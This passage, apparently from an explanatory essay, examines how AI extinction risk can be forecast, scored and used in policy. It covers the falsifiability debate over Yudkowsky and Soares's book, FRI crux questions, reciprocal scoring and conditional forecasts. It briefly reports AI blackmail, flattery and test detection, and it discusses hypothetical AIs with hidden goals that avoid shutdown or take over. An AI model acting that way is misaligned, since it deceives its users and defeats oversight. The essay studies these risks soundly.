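The traders' excess optimism fell from 16 percentage points to 14 and then to 1, and in 2018 the market was right about 18 of the 21 findings. This may not mean the field learned from its mistakes, because the traders and the subjects changed each time, and with about 20 findings in a study, chance alone could easily move the share that replicated by 10 points.

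If the traders did learn, they had an easier task than people who forecast AI. They always bet on the same kind of question, whether a published finding would replicate, and the answers came quickly enough to show how often replications usually succeed. A trader who had heard that most of the psychology findings failed to replicate could lower her estimate for the next batch. AI forecasters have no such rate for the next benchmark, which developers usually design to be harder because systems have mastered the previous one. Repeating the same questions, as LEAP has begun to do, at least lets researchers measure how much people revise their forecasts and whether they revise them enough.

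## Claims about AI that cannot be tested in time

Some people who study AI expect it to kill everyone. Nobody could score that prediction if it came true, and it may take until 2100 or later to be sure it was false. Forecasters therefore can't build a track record on extinction as they can on benchmark scores. In late 2025, this difficulty led to a public argument over whether the case for catastrophe is falsifiable. Researchers have meanwhile looked for earlier outcomes that could be scored instead.

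### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers using anything like today's training methods can't predict what goals will form inside an AI system. They also argue that once such systems are much more capable than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

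Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The three men founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about current training methods should apply to the systems those methods have already produced. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. But if the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, they write, "it is functionally unfalsifiable".

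Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away contrary evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about an AI's goals, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. The suspicion is compatible with the facts, but nobody believes it without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave well, and later said their theory had been compatible with both all along.

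The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. People dismiss the possibility of poisoning because they have known many colleagues and almost none were poisoners, but nobody has similar experience with AI systems that could kill everyone if they tried.

### A test that comes only once

Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but need those ideas to work once it is strong enough. If so, the decisive observation comes only once, and too late to be useful. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp divide. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company noticed and fixed problems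 with each version.

In a line-by-line reply, a forum writer who signs as S.K. points out that no known AI could survive without people or take over, so a system that tried would gain nothing. If that is right, Yudkowsky and Soares should also expect no plots today, and the absence of plots can't count against them. S.K. adds that leading systems can probably detect when someone is testing them. The middle stage would then help only if dangerous goals show up in it. Researchers can test this at least partly by training a model to have a hidden goal and seeing whether a second team finds it.

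Another reply is that a claim can be untestable now and still be true, as Copernicus's was. A commenter on a forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the feared behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that logical arguments are also legitimate evidence. Both points are fair. But a logical argument is only as reliable as its premises, and the premise that training produces unintended goals is a claim about how training works. The near-certainty in the book's title is hard to justify while the prediction can't be tested.

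Another reply is that the opposite claim is no more testable. S.K. comes close to this by saying that anyone who rejects the book must believe that extremely powerful AI is impossible, that people can make it safe by testing weaker versions, or that safety carries over from one system to the next. Nobody can check that superintelligent AI will be safe before it exists, and mostly good behavior from today's chatbots wouldn't help decide between the two claims, because both sides expect it.

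This reply works well against people who are sure that AI will be safe, but less well against someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance, because she doesn't claim to know the outcome. The view that developers can fix problems as they arise is also somewhat testable, since it would be much harder to defend if fixes that worked on weaker models kept failing on stronger ones.

### Evidence for one view over another

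Like the result of a bet, each observation in this dispute favours whichever view made it more likely. The likelihood ratio is the first view's probability for the observation divided by the second's, and it measures how strongly the observation favours the first view.

Suppose there are three views of AI: rapid progress followed by catastrophe, rapid progress with a good outcome, and progress that soon levels off. The first two each implied a 95% chance of rapid progress over the past few years, and the third implied a 20% chance. Seeing rapid progress therefore favours each of the first two over the third by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75 to 1. The table shows how the probabilities change for someone who began by considering all three views equally likely.

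| View | Before | Chance it gave to rapid progress | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, then catastrophe | 33% | 95% | 45% |
| Rapid progress, then a good outcome | 33% | 95% | 45% |
| Progress levels off | 33% | 20% | 10% |

People who expect catastrophe from AI and people who are optimistic about it can both fairly say that rapid progress has made their view more likely. But if rapid progress had a probability of 0.95 under both views, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing that progress doesn't change the odds between them. Every correct forecast of a benchmark score could leave those odds unchanged for the same reason.

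An observation can help decide between the catastrophe view and the optimistic view only if its probability differs between them. Suppose researchers plan to test whether advanced models secretly keep goals that training was meant to remove, and the chance of finding such goals is 60% under the catastrophe view and 20% under the optimistic view. Finding them would favour the catastrophe view by 3 to 1, and finding none would favour the optimistic view by 80 to 40, or 2 to 1. Someone evenly split between the views would move to 75% for catastrophe in the first case and 33% in the second. She thinks the first result has a 40% chance, so the average of her possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 50%, her starting point. The possible rise and fall always balance when weighted this way, so if seeing something would support a view, not seeing it has to count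 against that view, at least a little.

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by real AI systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, extreme flattery by ChatGPT and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. If so, years without any such cases should have made them less confident. This is a problem for them if they want to treat current AI as uninformative, and it makes their theory more testable than its critics say.

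Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theory that AI has alien drives with the theory that AI is easy to make nice, whereas Barnett and colleagues compare it with the theory that AI picks up human drives. Suppose such episodes had an 80% chance under both the alien and human theories, and a 20% chance under the easy-to-make-nice theory. The episodes would then favour the alien theory over the easy-to-make-nice theory by 4 to 1 but wouldn't favour it over the human theory, so each side could be right about its own comparison.

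S.K. suggests that the fixation of GPT-4o and some Claude models on spirals is harder to explain by human drives. Even if the drives are human, that may not be very reassuring, because, as a commenter on the forum copy points out, a single superintelligent person with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. Evidence about whether developers can reliably change a system's drives, whatever their origin, would be more useful.

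Yudkowsky has sometimes answered requests for predictions that can be tested sooner by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Any amateur can predict losing to a strong chess program, even though nobody can predict its moves. But the amateur's confidence comes from thousands of games that such programs have already won. AI takeovers have no comparable record, so confidence in predicting one needs another basis.

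### Early indicators that would change minds

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute, in April and May 2023, asked two groups of eleven people to look together for observations that would distinguish their views. The groups disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

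The outcome is untestable as defined, since it covers both extinction and a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

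Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also made similar long-run forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. For severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

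Participants then searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds and most of which would resolve by 2030. The institute rated each question by how much a person could expect its answer to move her estimate. For example, one of the better questions might have a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower a concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 6.2%. A no would raise it to 29.7%. The table gives each group's median answers for four of the real questions.

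| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters put extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
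| US growth averages 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

A question about evaluators' findings was one of the best at bringing the two sides together. A typical pair of participants could expect the answer to narrow their gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Economic growth, which people often bring up in arguments about AI, had no value as a crux for the median person in either group.

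Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising her estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk accounts for the full 0.1%. The groups also trusted different people. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while the concerned group's was whether safety researchers would become less worried. These questions are testable, but they mostly leave the problem to people in 2030, who will need their own evidence.

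An organiser can pay people for forecasting such indicators by applying a proper scoring rule when the questions resolve, although participants in this project earned an hourly wage. The rule rewards a forecaster for knowing whether evaluators will find dangerous abilities, but it can't reward her for knowing how strongly that finding indicates a catastrophe by 2100.

Participants' estimates of that link were also unstable. One question asked for the risk of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar version, it was 17%, which was lower than their estimate if the events didn't happen. They also expected most new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them changed their minds during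 the project because of how policymakers were reacting.

The failure to converge isn't unusual for this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together, whereas the participants in the AI project had only arguments to rely on. The participants will have a better chance to learn in 2030, when most of the questions resolve.

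### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one thing is if another happens. The organiser scores the forecast as usual if the condition is met, and otherwise voids it and returns any stakes. Such questions seem useful for comparing policies, because one can ask about the risk with and without a law and take the difference.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) warn against treating the difference between forecasts with and without a policy as the policy's effect. In their example, governments are most likely to mandate masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster may correctly expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

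AI laws could mislead forecasters in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be dangerous in the next few years and an 80% chance that it stays fairly safe. A law requiring safety testing would cut the chance of a serious accident by a third in either case. Governments have an 80% chance of passing it if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if AI is fairly safe.

| | Chance of law | Accident without the law | Accident with the law |
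|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| AI is calm | 20% | 3% | 2% |
| Correct conditional forecast | | 4.6% | 11% |

In the last row, the law seems to more than double the risk because half of the futures with the law are dangerous ones, compared with about 6% of those without it. Both forecasts are right and would score well, but a government that read them as advice would scrap a useful law.

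Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the law came into force immediately and everything else stayed the same. This question addresses the law's effect, but no scoring rule based on events can grade the answers, since at most one of the two futures, with the law or without it, will happen.

Alexander describes how AI forecasters might get around this. A program could consider many other variables, such as the state of the economy, and compare futures that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask a person to work through them all, but an AI would only need more computing. It is unclear whether AI can do this well. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

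The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they can compare what happens with and without the change. Successful forecasts in a game would be encouraging but wouldn't show much about forecasts of existential catastrophe, because researchers can't replay the real world, which also lacks a game's fixed rules.

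Conditional questions about catastrophe can also take too long to score. Even if the condition resolves in 2030, the outcome may not resolve until 2100, after the forecaster's career has ended.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues propose to grade such forecasts against other people's forecasts. An organiser using reciprocal scoring:

1. recruits forecasters with strong records;
2. divides them into two groups that can't communicate;
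3. asks everyone to predict the median forecast of the other group;
4. pays each person more the smaller the squared distance between her answer and that median.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

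Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't by itself favour careful answers. In Karger and colleagues' example, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by switching alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the careful work, and that such work leads to the same answer, the others have to do it too if they want to win.

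Rewarding forecasters for coming close to a panel of superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy in an experiment on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They told one group that the five most accurate people would win $100 each, and another that the prizes would go to those who came closest to the panel. A third group could win only by lottery. The table shows median errors on a standard scale, where lower is better.

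| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no scoring | 433 | −0.34 |
| Scored against events | 423 | −0.53 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

The difference between the two scored groups was far from significant, and both clearly beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

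The experiment shows that people work about as hard to match respected forecasters as they do to match events, but it provides much less evidence about forecasts for 2100. Someone guessing a superforecaster's prediction of oil prices three weeks from now can look up today's price, and so can the superforecaster, but no such common starting point exists for the risk of extinction.

As with WOMAC, a forecaster scores better by ignoring information that she thinks the others lack. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large groups. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But an employee who has seen confidential results at an AI company can't assume this, because the company hides them from all 50 people. Karger and colleagues also warn that two friends in different groups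 could agree on their answers beforehand, so the organiser should keep membership secret.

Shared mistakes are a harder problem for reciprocal scoring. In the mathematical model behind it, each forecaster gets a noisy but unbiased hint of the truth, so errors tend to cancel out. If everyone's hints are equally low, forecasters can predict each other perfectly and collect the prize. Most forecasters made this kind of error about AI progress, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for it.

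The choice of panel also matters. In the 2022 tournament, someone paid to match the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI should have said about 0.4%, and someone paid to match the AI experts' estimate should have said about 3%, regardless of what either believed. When two groups disagree this much, the organiser has to settle the disputed question of whose opinion counts as the truth.

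The method is more useful for policy questions on which good forecasters share a lot of knowledge. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, first under current conditions and then under 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that their recommendations look good in hindsight. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, proposes using the method for other judgments that can't be scored against events, such as how insightful an explanation is or how much a question would reveal.

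### Settling on later opinions

A market can also settle on a later forecast instead of the outcome itself. Suppose a contract pays one cent in 2030 for each percentage point of probability that a panel then gives to an AI catastrophe by 2100. A trader thinks there is a one in four chance that alarming evidence will raise the panel's estimate to 30%, and that otherwise it will be 2%. To her, the contract is worth 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 2, or 9 cents. If the panel will be honest and well informed, 9% is also a sensible estimate of the risk today. The same calculation applies if the contract settles on a market price in 2030 instead.

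If each contract settles on the price of the next one, traders get paid within a few years, but they profit from predicting opinion, which may differ from the truth for decades. Karger and colleagues mention the economist John Maynard Keynes's image of a newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. A mistaken belief can sustain itself as long as traders expect it to last. Anyone with enough money could also push the price up on the day of settlement, when it determines how much holders of the contract are paid.

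A named judge, such as Daniel Litt in the question about mathematicians, avoids the trading problem. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will almost certainly have a clear answer, but people who define general intelligence differently from Bostrom may not accept it.

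### Does short-run accuracy identify the right long-run view?

Even when long-term forecasts can't be tested in time, they can be compared with the forecasters' accuracy on questions that have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its 2022 tournament, comparing each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't have a distinctive view of those risks.

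This is a fair reason to distrust anyone who says the good forecasters are on their side. Neither the sceptics nor the worried participants can dismiss the other group as bad forecasters.

The institute could easily have missed a real connection between forecasting skill and views on risk. The participants' accuracy differed little, and 38 questions measure it imprecisely. If only a tenth of the variation in their scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on risk would show up as 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. The result therefore doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions.

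Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100, not that their skill extends that far. Most evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

On the AI questions alone, experts were more accurate than superforecasters, and they were also more worried. This gives some support to the experts' view, because the sceptics argued partly that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous, and AI has progressed faster than they expected. But the sceptics in the 2023 project already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all cognitive work by 2100. They mostly doubted that such AI would want to kill everyone, or be able to, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

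### Are the probabilities reliable enough for policy?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as a car insurer does, or by deriving it from a well-tested theory. Neither method works for extinction by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody has a track record of good judgment on such questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

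The evidence in this section mostly supports their premise. After weeks on the question, careful people still gave estimates of 0.12% and 20%, which differ by a factor of about 170. Ordinary scoring would barely penalize someone who habitually overstates small risks, since reporting 3% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.001.

It is less clear what governments should conclude. A government that ignores a risk because nobody can measure it is also making an unreliable judgment, that the risk is small. *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises an editorial in *Nature* for dismissing talk of AI catastrophe as "fearmongering", argues that the bar for taking such a danger seriously should be low. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* says that people who dismiss the risk must either be confident that it is negligible or think that one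 should ignore it even if it isn't, and finds both positions unreasonable. Both are good answers to someone who treats unreliable numbers as a reason to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor need not conclude that governments should do nothing, because governments can adopt policies that make sense at any level of risk.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests reporting ignorance explicitly instead of combining everything into one number. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. CSET calls the lower figure "belief" and the upper figure "plausibility". For AI catastrophe, belief might be close to zero and plausibility quite high, and reporting both would be more honest than reporting their average.

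A wide range of estimates is good enough for some decisions. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance should lead to the same policy, because both are "too damn high". Funding for safety research or independent testing costs little compared with even a 1% risk. But the decision on a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, can depend on the estimate. A government that thought a ban was justified only when the risk was above 1% would reject it at the sceptics' 0.12% and support it at the concerned group's 20%, and so far there is no test to show which figure it should use.
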